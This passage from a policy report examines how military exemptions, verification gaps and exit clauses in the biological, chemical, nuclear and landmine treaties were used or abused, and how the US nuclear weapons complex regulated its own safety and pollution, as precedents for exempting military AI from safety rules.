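| Inspection | None | Routine inspections, and challenge inspections at a member's request |
| Where complaints go | UN Security Council, where five states have a veto | The treaty's own organisation, which can decide by vote |

### A protective purpose and no inspectors

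*Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the 1972 convention supplements the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of biological weapons. The convention also bans its members from developing, producing or keeping them. But its ban on germs and toxins covers only those with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

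The drafters could hardly have avoided this allowance, because vaccine makers need the germ they are trying to defeat and armies need agents to test their masks and alarms against. But a laboratory working on a vaccine can look much like one working on a weapon, with the same staff, freezers and locked doors. They differ in purpose, and the convention gives nobody the right to inspect them.

Western governments accepted this in 1972 partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, many military planners doubted that such weapons were useful, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors.

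### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, signed in April 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Some of those products were real, which made the cover more convincing. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed about 30,000 people.

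In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The United States accused Moscow in 1980 of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no inspectors to send, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action by the Security Council.

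Better evidence came from insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites under tight restrictions. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An independent team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

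Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years, and Russia never let foreign experts into its military laboratories.

The exemption gave the Soviet government a respectable explanation for the programme's buildings, staff and purchases, and no outsider could check it. It did not make the programme legal, and a government willing to lie on that scale would probably have cheated under a stricter text too. The lack of inspection also hurt states that complied. According to Alibek, many people in the Soviet programme believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, and the United States had no inspection record to prove them wrong.

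### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret American projects, all of which the government described as defensive. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb to learn how well it worked. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from equipment on open sale, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had run it with harmless organisms. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

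The bomb caused the most serious legal dispute. The convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for defence. Some officials in the Clinton administration had argued that this clause ruled out even a partial copy of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Others replied that a copy made for testing was not designed for hostile purposes. The Bush administration agreed with the others and said that all three projects were lawful.

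Of the three projects, the plant is the easiest to defend because it never made anything dangerous. The bomb is the hardest to defend because the same defence would let any state build a weapon by saying it was studying the threat. If American intelligence had found these projects in Iraq, it would very likely have reported them as signs of a weapons programme.

The United States had also left the projects out of the annual reports on biological defence that members had agreed to exchange. It had a reason for secrecy, because an enemy can learn from a published list of tests which attacks a country fears it can't stop. But there was no procedure for a confidential inspection, which could have protected that information and still let an outsider confirm that the work was defensive.

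### The failed protocol and the current talks

Governments had spent more than six years trying to create a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. A negotiating group in Geneva began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention, and its chairman produced a complete draft in 2001. The draft included "clarification visits". *The Challenge Inspection System of the CWC* (Asada, 2006) compares these visits with an International Atomic Energy Agency procedure for resolving questions about a site without accusing the host of a breach.

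On 25 July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper report, the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator said that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American defence and business secrets at risk. The first objection had some merit, because a biological programme can fit into a small building that no state would declare. It is less convincing as a reason to reject all visits, since the Soviet programme had used dozens of large sites. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference was suspended for almost a year.

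Formal talks on verification resumed only after December 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it was still meeting in Geneva in December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres told the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel, which would give negotiators more to agree on.

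### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police forces around the world use tear gas, and few governments would have joined a treaty that banned police from using it. But the word "including" leaves unclear how far the exemption extends beyond riot control. Read narrowly, it allows police little beyond ordinary riot-control agents, which briefly irritate the eyes and airways, while a broad reading also allows other chemicals, as long as the type and quantity suit the task.

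Russia acted on the broad reading in October 2002. Chechen militants had seized a Moscow theatre with more than 900 people inside and threatened to blow it up. After three days, security forces pumped in an aerosol that acts on the brain, stormed the building and shot the militants. About 130 hostages died, roughly one in seven, nearly all from the effects of the chemical.

The government had some grounds for using the gas, because the militants had explosives and might have killed everyone. In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use it. But the court found that Russia had violated the right to life, because the authorities had planned the rescue badly and had not investigated it properly. Doctors did not know what they were treating because the government kept the gas's identity secret, and this probably led to more deaths.

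The weapons treaty requires members to name the riot-control agents they hold, but not other chemicals they keep for law enforcement. Russia therefore had no duty to tell anyone about the chemical before the siege, and no state formally accused it of a breach afterwards. The treaty's first major conference was held six months after the siege. In a review of the conference, Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, listed a better understanding of the rules on incapacitating chemicals among the remaining tasks.

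### The decision of 2021

Governments did not narrow the exemption until 2021. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, had a board of scientists examine the chemicals involved. The board concluded that a drug used safely in a hospital can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol, because some people in a room breathe in far more than others. It also concluded that such drugs do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot-control agent.

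The United States led the effort to turn these findings into a rule. The State Department says one reason was its concern that Russia and Iran were pursuing such chemicals for offensive use. In other words, it feared that the two countries were using a police exemption to cover military work.

The OPCW's Executive Council considered a draft decision in March 2020 but postponed it (Dando, 2020). Russia wanted the members to define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and then amend the treaty. This would have been more orderly, but a single vote against an amendment defeats it, so Russia would have gained a veto. Iran (2021) objected that the draft had "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". After the vote, Russia's envoy complained that the decision named no chemicals and that about 10,000 substances fitted the description, many of them commonly used in farming and medicine,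 according to TASS.

OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The members adopted the decision, which had 52 co-sponsors, on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10. It concerns a way of using the chemicals and does not restrict farmers or hospitals. OPCW (2021) notes that the decision does not address other permitted purposes.

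Under this decision, a repeat of the Moscow operation would break the treaty as most voting members understand it. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* points out that a state that voted against the decision may still claim not to be bound by it. The decision also did not add a duty to declare these chemicals, so outsiders are still likely to learn of a stock only after someone uses it.

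### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". One reason is that a soldier under attack can't tell tear gas from a lethal agent and may retaliate with lethal chemical weapons. Another is that tear gas can drive troops out of cover so that other weapons can kill them.

Dutch and German intelligence services report that Russian forces in Ukraine use drones to drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts, then attack the soldiers who run out with drones or artillery, according to a summary by IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute. The services also reported the use of chloropicrin, a more dangerous chemical. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

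In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained a common riot-control agent. The OPCW's mandate did not allow it to identify who had used the agent. In March 2026, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the organisation's offer to provide technical help to Ukrainian-led efforts to identify those responsible.

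The law-enforcement exemption does not excuse the use of tear gas in war, but it makes that use harder to prevent. A state may lawfully own large amounts of tear gas and breaches the treaty only when it uses the gas on the battlefield, so inspectors cannot treat a full warehouse as a violation.

The United States, like Russia, has wanted to allow some military use. Before the US Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it required the president to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of riot-control agents in certain circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). These included some peacekeeping missions, which are very different from trench warfare but also stretch the definition of police work.

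### The American power to refuse inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. Asada explains that the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. The host can keep the team out of the site for up to five days and use *managed access* to hide unrelated secrets, but it has no right to refuse the inspection.

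Congress gave the president such a power anyway in the 1998 law that implemented the treaty. Under *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect any American facility after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The clause is self-judging, and the section does not require the president to get a court's approval or publish a reason. Asada concludes that the United States would break the treaty if a president used this power against a challenge inspection.

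The exemption's supporters in Congress worried that foreign inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. The worry was reasonable, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already dealt with much of it through managed access and a rule that lets a host country follow its own constitutional limits on searches. Smithson (1998) noted in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspection rules. These groups had the most secrets to lose, and they had not asked for the exemption.

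No president has refused a challenge inspection, because no member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No president is known to have used the power against a routine inspection either. But American officials did limit routine inspections in other ways. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that they drew the boundaries of industrial sites so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals.

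Tucker wrote that India and Russia had begun to copy the American law. Section 4 of the Parliament of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) lets the government deny an inspection that it considers against India's national security "or economic interests". The Indian clause covers only chemical weapons production facilities, while the American one covers any facility. But India's economic ground has little to do with the reasons for a security exemption. At the 2003 review conference, the United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Iran replied that the American law itself violated the treaty.

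The power may therefore have done harm without anyone using it. A government has a reason not to make the first request if it expects a retaliatory one and knows that its own president might refuse it. But Asada gives other reasons for American restraint: an inspection that found nothing might clear a guilty state in the public's eyes, a request could reveal intelligence sources, and relations with the accused state would suffer. Britain argued for regular challenge inspections but never requested one, which suggests that the American law was at most part of the explanation.

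### What the chemical treaty achieved

Despite these exemptions, the convention achieved most of its aims. Before it took effect, only Russia and the United States admitted to having chemical weapons. Tucker reported that India and South Korea declared stockpiles after years of denial. Other states followed. Declared stockpiles totaled 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, records that the OPCW completed the disarmament of all declared stockpiles in 2023. The original deadline was 2007, and the United States finished last, but inspectors verified the destruction.

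Declared stockpiles may not be all that a state holds, as the case of Syria shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and gave up a stockpile. A March 2026 OPCW report lists four investigations that found that the Syrian armed forces had used chemical weapons. Some of the attacks involved chlorine, which any state may keep for treating water. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained better access, and the head of the OPCW (2025) said there was "no doubt" that the old authorities had continuously tried to mislead them. A later OPCW report (2026) describes a visit to a site with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons.

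Syria lied to the inspectors about the extent of its programme, but they did not believe it. They compared its declaration with their samples and reported for years that the two did not match. The Soviet Union, by contrast, never had to file a testable declaration about its biological laboratories.

### Why the two records differ

Inspection can't fully explain why the chemical weapons treaty worked better than the biological one. Chemical arsenals weigh thousands of tonnes and need large depots, while a biological programme can be much smaller and easier to hide. The timing also helped. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile, and the Cold War was over when governments signed the treaty in 1993. Governments might have destroyed many of these weapons without the treaty, though probably more slowly and with less proof.

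A comparison within the chemical treaty avoids some of these problems, because the members and the period are the same. Where states had to declare their weapons and let inspectors count them, they destroyed their stockpiles. The treaty required much less information about chemicals for law enforcement, so Russia could prepare the Moscow operation without telling anyone. In both cases, the outcome depended less on the wording of the permitted purposes than on whether a state relying on them had to show anything to an outsider.

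Members of the chemical treaty could also correct its exemption by vote. It took them 19 years after the siege, but they were able to outvote Russia. The biological convention has no comparable decision-making body, and its members normally work by consensus, so one government's refusal stopped the protocol in 2001.

Inspectors might still have missed some of the Soviet laboratories. Sverdlovsk would have been an easier case, because the geographic pattern of deaths pointed to a single military compound. Meselson's team showed this with only visits, interviews and a map, but it had to wait 13 years for permission to go.

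## How were military exceptions and exit clauses used in nuclear and landmine treaties?

Nuclear inspections are easier than inspections of biological laboratories because inspectors can weigh and measure the material needed for a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear-armed, and its other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Each of those other members must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and report its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare these reports with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. The IAEA's standard agreement aims for timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" to weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security non-profit, gives the agency's figures as 8 kg of plutonium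 or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

### Uranium for submarines

The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy. Several governments wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships when they negotiated the treaty. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state without nuclear weapons take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives.

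The state must first tell the IAEA what the military activity is, confirm that it breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use, and undertake not to put the material into a weapon. The state and the agency then make an arrangement specifying, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. The agency must know the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency's consent covers only timing, procedure and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

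Suppose a state removes 1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium from storage to fuel its submarines, enough for about 40 bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure. The agency knows how much left storage, but it may not be able to tell whether 25 kg, enough for one bomb, went missing on the way to the reactor, because the fuel workshop and the reactor design are military secrets. The reactor also consumes part of the uranium over years at sea, so an inspector would need to know how hard the navy had run it to work out how much should be left.

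Canada planned a nuclear submarine fleet in 1987 and dropped the plan in 1989. Brazil has been working on a nuclear submarine since the late 1970s. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors at some point, and Iranian officials have at times cited ship fuel as a reason to enrich uranium well beyond what power stations need. Australia announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines in 2021. In September 2026 South Korea formally asked to begin talks on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). No state is publicly known to have completed such an arrangement, so the exception has no history of abuse, and the dispute is about what it would allow.

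Australia is acquiring its nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, a partnership with the United States and the United Kingdom. Kwong and Dalton (2026), in *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, explain that it will buy American boats from the early 2030s and deploy a jointly developed model in the 2040s. The reactors' highly enriched uranium will arrive in complete welded units and last for the life of the boat. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna says that the partners' agreement, in force since January 2025, forbids any transfer of nuclear material until Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. Australia and the agency were still negotiating that arrangement in June 2026, including technical questions such as which sites the agency will treat as one unit when it accounts for nuclear material. The finished text will go to the agency's governing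 board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

Brazil's navy owns and runs the country's uranium enrichment programme. Its nuclear submarine will use low-enriched fuel and need refuelling several times during its service life. Brazil's safeguards agreement, which also covers Argentina and a joint inspection agency, ABACC, provides for "special procedures" for submarine fuel, whereas the standard text provides for safeguards not to apply. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, finds the basic provisions of the two texts essentially the same. Rauf also reports that Brazil's talks had made more initial progress than Australia's, but that other governments still had no clear picture of either. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna defended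 every member's right to hold such talks in confidence, a right Australia also relies on.

China, which the Australian submarines are partly meant to deter, has led the opposition. A paper that the IAEA circulated for China describes AUKUS as an unprecedented large-scale transfer of weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. The AUKUS partners replied in *Nuclear safeguards* (2025) that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion. The partners have the better legal case. The head of the IAEA said in March 2023 that the clause lets Australia use safeguarded material for submarine propulsion if it makes an arrangement first (IAEA, 2023). The partners also said, in *Australia's naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), that the arrangement "will not remove nuclear material from IAEA oversight", but nobody can test that promise until the arrangement exists.

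The risk that Australia would build a bomb this way looks small. It would have to cut open a welded reactor, lose a submarine, and extract the uranium in a chemical plant that it has promised not to build. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse such promises. That is a fair question about a programme that will last for decades, but the United States and Britain would have a good chance of noticing. Brazil's fuel, by contrast, would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, but its navy has the technology to do that, and each refuelling adds a batch that inspectors must account for.

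The stronger objection, which Rauf makes in InDepthNews, is that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every other non-nuclear state. The AUKUS partners first presented theirs as a standard for others, but stopped after criticism. South Korea is already a more worrying case than Australia because, as the IAEA reported in 2004, it had failed to declare experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The agency's head called this a matter of serious concern. A government that wanted a bomb could ask for Australia's terms and would have a legal argument for getting them.

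### Military material outside the security rules

Safeguards are meant to detect governments that divert their own nuclear material, while the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals with thieves and terrorists. Governments adopted the convention in 1979, mainly to protect material in international transport, and an amendment agreed in 2005 extended it to domestic storage and nuclear plants. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) quotes the amendment's exclusion of nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility that contains it. American officials told the committee that the original treaty had excluded such material implicitly, and that they had put the exclusion in writing "to preclude any potential for compromise of national security".

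The exclusion also applies to the recovery of stolen material. If thieves take uranium from a civilian research reactor into a neighbouring state, the convention requires that state to help recover it as far as it feasibly can, but there is no such duty if the uranium came from a naval store. The committee expected that the United States would help anyway. NTI's *Non-Paper* adds that the IAEA's security guidelines do not cover military material, and that governments do not routinely open it to peer review. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to protect weapons-related material effectively, but it sets no technical standard and does not provide for inspections.

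States have not always guarded their military nuclear material well. In November 1993, a Russian naval officer got through a hole in a fence near Murmansk and took about 4.5 kg of enriched uranium from a submarine fuel store. A military investigator later said that potatoes were probably better guarded. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences of an American weapons site in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The exclusion of military material from the treaty is not clearly to blame for either incident. Thieves also stole from Russian civilian institutes in the early 1990s, and the United States later paid for better security at Russian naval and warhead sites even though no treaty required it to.

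How much material is outside the security rules depends on what one counts. The best figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) puts the world's weapons-usable material at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Its figures support three different shares:

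| What counts as outside | Tonnes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Material in weapons or available for them | 1,240 (1,100 uranium, 140 plutonium) | 69% |
| Everything that governments have not declared civilian | About 1,470 | 81% |
| Everything not under international safeguards or monitoring | About 1,640 | 90% |

The middle figure is the best estimate for the security rules, because the convention covers material in peaceful use. It is the total minus declared civilian stocks of about 338 tonnes. Nearly all of the 338 tonnes is plutonium, with the largest amounts in Britain (116.8 tonnes), France (99.5) and Russia (66.1). The result is approximate because most of the figures for military stocks are outside estimates. The 90 per cent in the bottom row is the share of material that no foreign inspector counts.

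The share has hardly changed despite a decade of attention. Lugar and Bieniawski, in *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, put it at 83 per cent before the 2016 nuclear security summit, and NTI had earlier put it at 85 per cent, counting warheads, naval fuel and material that governments had declared surplus to military needs.

The first two rows of the table differ by about 230 tonnes, which governments have set aside for ships and reactors or promised not to use in weapons. They can withdraw these promises. In October 2025, Russia formally ended its participation in an agreement with the United States under which it had pledged 25 tonnes of weapons plutonium to peaceful use. France says it will, if necessary, make new warheads from material it released when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s.

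### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Whether that condition is met is largely for the member itself to judge. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but their samples indicated that it had done so more than once. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding waste from this work. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

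On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the International Atomic Energy Agency's demand for special inspections. It suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the notice period ended. The following year, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for an American promise of fuel oil and two modern reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea broke the agency's seals, expelled its inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

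Many governments doubted that North Korea could revive its old withdrawal notice, but NPT conferences have never settled whether it is still a member. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so a valid exit also ends the agency's right to inspect. After announcing its withdrawal, North Korea separated plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring since 1994, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

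North Korea's withdrawal was an abuse of the clause by the tests used earlier for exemptions. It followed evidence that North Korea had broken its safeguards duties, and it let the government conceal what inspectors were about to examine. North Korea had real security fears as a small state facing the United States, and Article X protects states in that position. But a state that leaves because of a threat has no obvious need to hide waste from its years as a member. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving, but this principle is hard to enforce once inspectors have left.

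### Departures from the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It responded to the harm mines do to civilians, often long after a war. In 2025 mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

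The Mine Ban Treaty has no exception for national defence and allows no reservations. Any member may leave, but Article 20 requires it to fully explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop states from leaving when they would most want to use mines.

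In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa landmine treaty, and on 1 April Finland announced its own plan to leave. Their public reasons were fairly strong. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The ministers argued that their armies should have the same means of slowing an invasion. All five parliaments voted on the exit, and the governments gave notice and waited the six months the treaty requires. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026.

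Campaigners against mines think the five states were wrong to withdraw from the landmine treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay, though its border is much shorter than Finland's. Even if the withdrawals were unwise, the five states used the exit clause as the treaty intended. They announced their withdrawals openly, gave the real reason, and met their obligations until the notice period ended.

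Ukraine could not do the same, because it was already at war. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but under Article 20 withdrawal could not take effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine therefore told the UN that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The text supports them, since a right to suspend in wartime would defeat the rule that delays withdrawal until a war is over. Ukraine's defenders can answer that the rule leaves an invaded state bound while the invader is free to use mines. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it does not change the rule's meaning.

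There is evidence that Ukraine used mines well before it suspended the treaty. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian forces had scattered them by rocket around Izium while Russia occupied the city. Balakirev (2026), in *Киев нарушает Оттавскую конвенцию, наладив выпуск мин на 3D-принтерах*, cites the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' 2026 report for the claims that Ukrainian firms and individuals had made mines since 2024 and that troops had delivered them by artillery and drone. The article was published by Russian state media and omits Russia's own mines, so it is a poor guide to which side is more to blame. It does include the Ukrainian government's denial of the production.

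Article 20 therefore worked only in part. It kept Ukraine legally bound, which gives other members grounds to object now and to demand that it destroy its mines after the war, but it did not keep mines off the battlefield. The rule may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave the treaty early. If Poland had waited until it was invaded, it could not have left until the war ended, so a Polish government that thought it might ever need mines had a reason to withdraw in peacetime.

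### Does leaving in public cost more?

A state that openly leaves a treaty has to announce its decision, defend it, and accept the reaction, all of which a state with a hidden exemption might avoid. The Soviet Union did none of this for its secret germ laboratories, at least until defectors exposed them.

The landmine departures fit this only loosely. The five governments had to explain their decisions to their parliaments and the UN, and campaigners and other members criticized them. But their allies did not punish them, and each probably drew less blame because they acted within months of one another. Leaving may even have been popular at home, where many voters feared Russia more than they disliked mines.

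North Korea faced few consequences at first for leaving the treaty. Its threat to leave in 1993 helped it obtain an offer of fuel and reactors. After it left in 2003, the IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. UN sanctions came in October 2006, days after North Korea's bomb test, when the Council also demanded that it return to the treaty. Its earlier concealment had also had consequences, because the inspectors' findings had started the crisis.

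The submarine cases suggest that openness burdens a state even when it does not withdraw from a treaty. Australia has more to explain than the United States or Russia, although it is the one that has promised not to build nuclear weapons. It announced its plan, must reach an agreement with the IAEA before it receives any fuel, and has spent years answering Chinese objections at the agency's board. The United States and Russia run naval reactors on highly enriched uranium but need no such agreement with the agency, because the NPT never required them to put military fuel under safeguards.

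Ukraine is the closest thing to a test within one country of whether publicity increases the diplomatic consequences of departing from a landmine treaty. Human rights groups criticised the reported use of mines around Izium, but the United States still agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with more anti-personnel mines. When Ukraine openly suspended the treaty, Canada, one of its firm supporters, objected on legal grounds. This is some evidence that publicity increases the consequences, but it is modest because Canada objected to the legal claim and continued to support Ukraine's defence.

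## What happened when militaries regulated their own safety and pollution?

Exemptions in weapons treaties mostly concern what states might do to their enemies. A military can also accidentally harm its own workers and people living nearby, and such accidents are a large part of the risk of exempting military AI from safety rules. The closest precedent is the American nuclear weapons industry, which for about four decades wrote its own safety rules, checked its own compliance and classified many of the results.

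### How the weapons plants policed themselves

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the wartime bomb plants in 1947. It hired companies such as General Electric and Dow Chemical to run them. The commission set the production targets, wrote the limits on radiation and waste, and sent its own staff to check compliance. If those staff found a serious hazard, fixing it could delay the output the commission had promised.

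The secrecy had a good reason at first, because Soviet analysts could have used the volume of waste to work out how many bombs the United States was making. Officials also had worse reasons for secrecy. In 1947 a commission official ordered colleagues to keep secret any papers on human radiation experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to end the conflict between regulating the nuclear industry and promoting it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). Civilian reactors got a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the weapons plants went to what became the Department of Energy, whose secretary still both runs and regulates them. Sosson's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a department presentation, quotes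 the statute's description of the secretary as "operator and regulator".

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington state, made about two-thirds of the plutonium for the American arsenal. In its first years it released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, compared with about 20 curies from the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Some of Hanford's iodine came from a deliberate release in December 1949, apparently to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. People downwind learned of the releases only in 1986, when local groups and reporters got the Department of Energy to publish 19,000 pages of records. A later federal study of about 3,400 people found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses, so the harm to health may have been smaller than many residents believe. The site itself is certainly damaged. It has 177 underground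 tanks of radioactive waste, and dozens have probably leaked.

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium cores for nuclear bombs. After a fire there in 1969, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that most of it had come from leaking drums of contaminated oil, a leak the neighbours hadn't heard about.

Civilian factories also dumped poisons in the 1950s, often legally, so self-regulation does not explain everything that went wrong. A fairer comparison starts in 1976, when Congress passed a hazardous waste law that civilian factories had to obey. The Department of Energy maintained that the law did not cover its weapons plants.

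### The court ruling and the raid

In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had lost about two million pounds of mercury since 1950. Two environmental groups sued. The department argued that the federal hazardous waste law excluded activities under the Atomic Energy Act, and that compliance would expose classified information.

A federal court rejected the argument in April 1984. It held that the waste law applied wherever it was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and that the plant had also discharged pollutants into water without a permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984). Two months earlier, the Department of Justice had concluded in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (Olson 1984) that the plants were "generally subject" to the waste law. It thought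 the Department of Energy could still escape particular requirements, such as any that would force it to publish restricted nuclear data. The Department of Energy had claimed a scope exclusion but ended up with an exception that it had to justify one rule at a time.

The ruling left radioactive material itself mostly under the department's control. It took more litigation to settle how to treat chemical waste mixed with radioactive waste. In 1990 another court held that the waste law covered such mixtures at Rocky Flats, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990).

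On 6 June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the Rocky Flats plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes, an extraordinary step for one part of a government to take against another. Three weeks later, the energy secretary announced that at least 51 per cent of contractors' bonuses would depend on safety and environmental performance. The investigators' most dramatic suspicion, that the plant secretly burned waste at night, did not hold up. But Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences, including illegal waste storage and water pollution, and paid $18.5 million.

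The cleanup of Rocky Flats took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining work at Hanford would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Some of that expense was unavoidable, since making plutonium produces radioactive waste. Nobody has worked out how much money better storage from the start would have saved.

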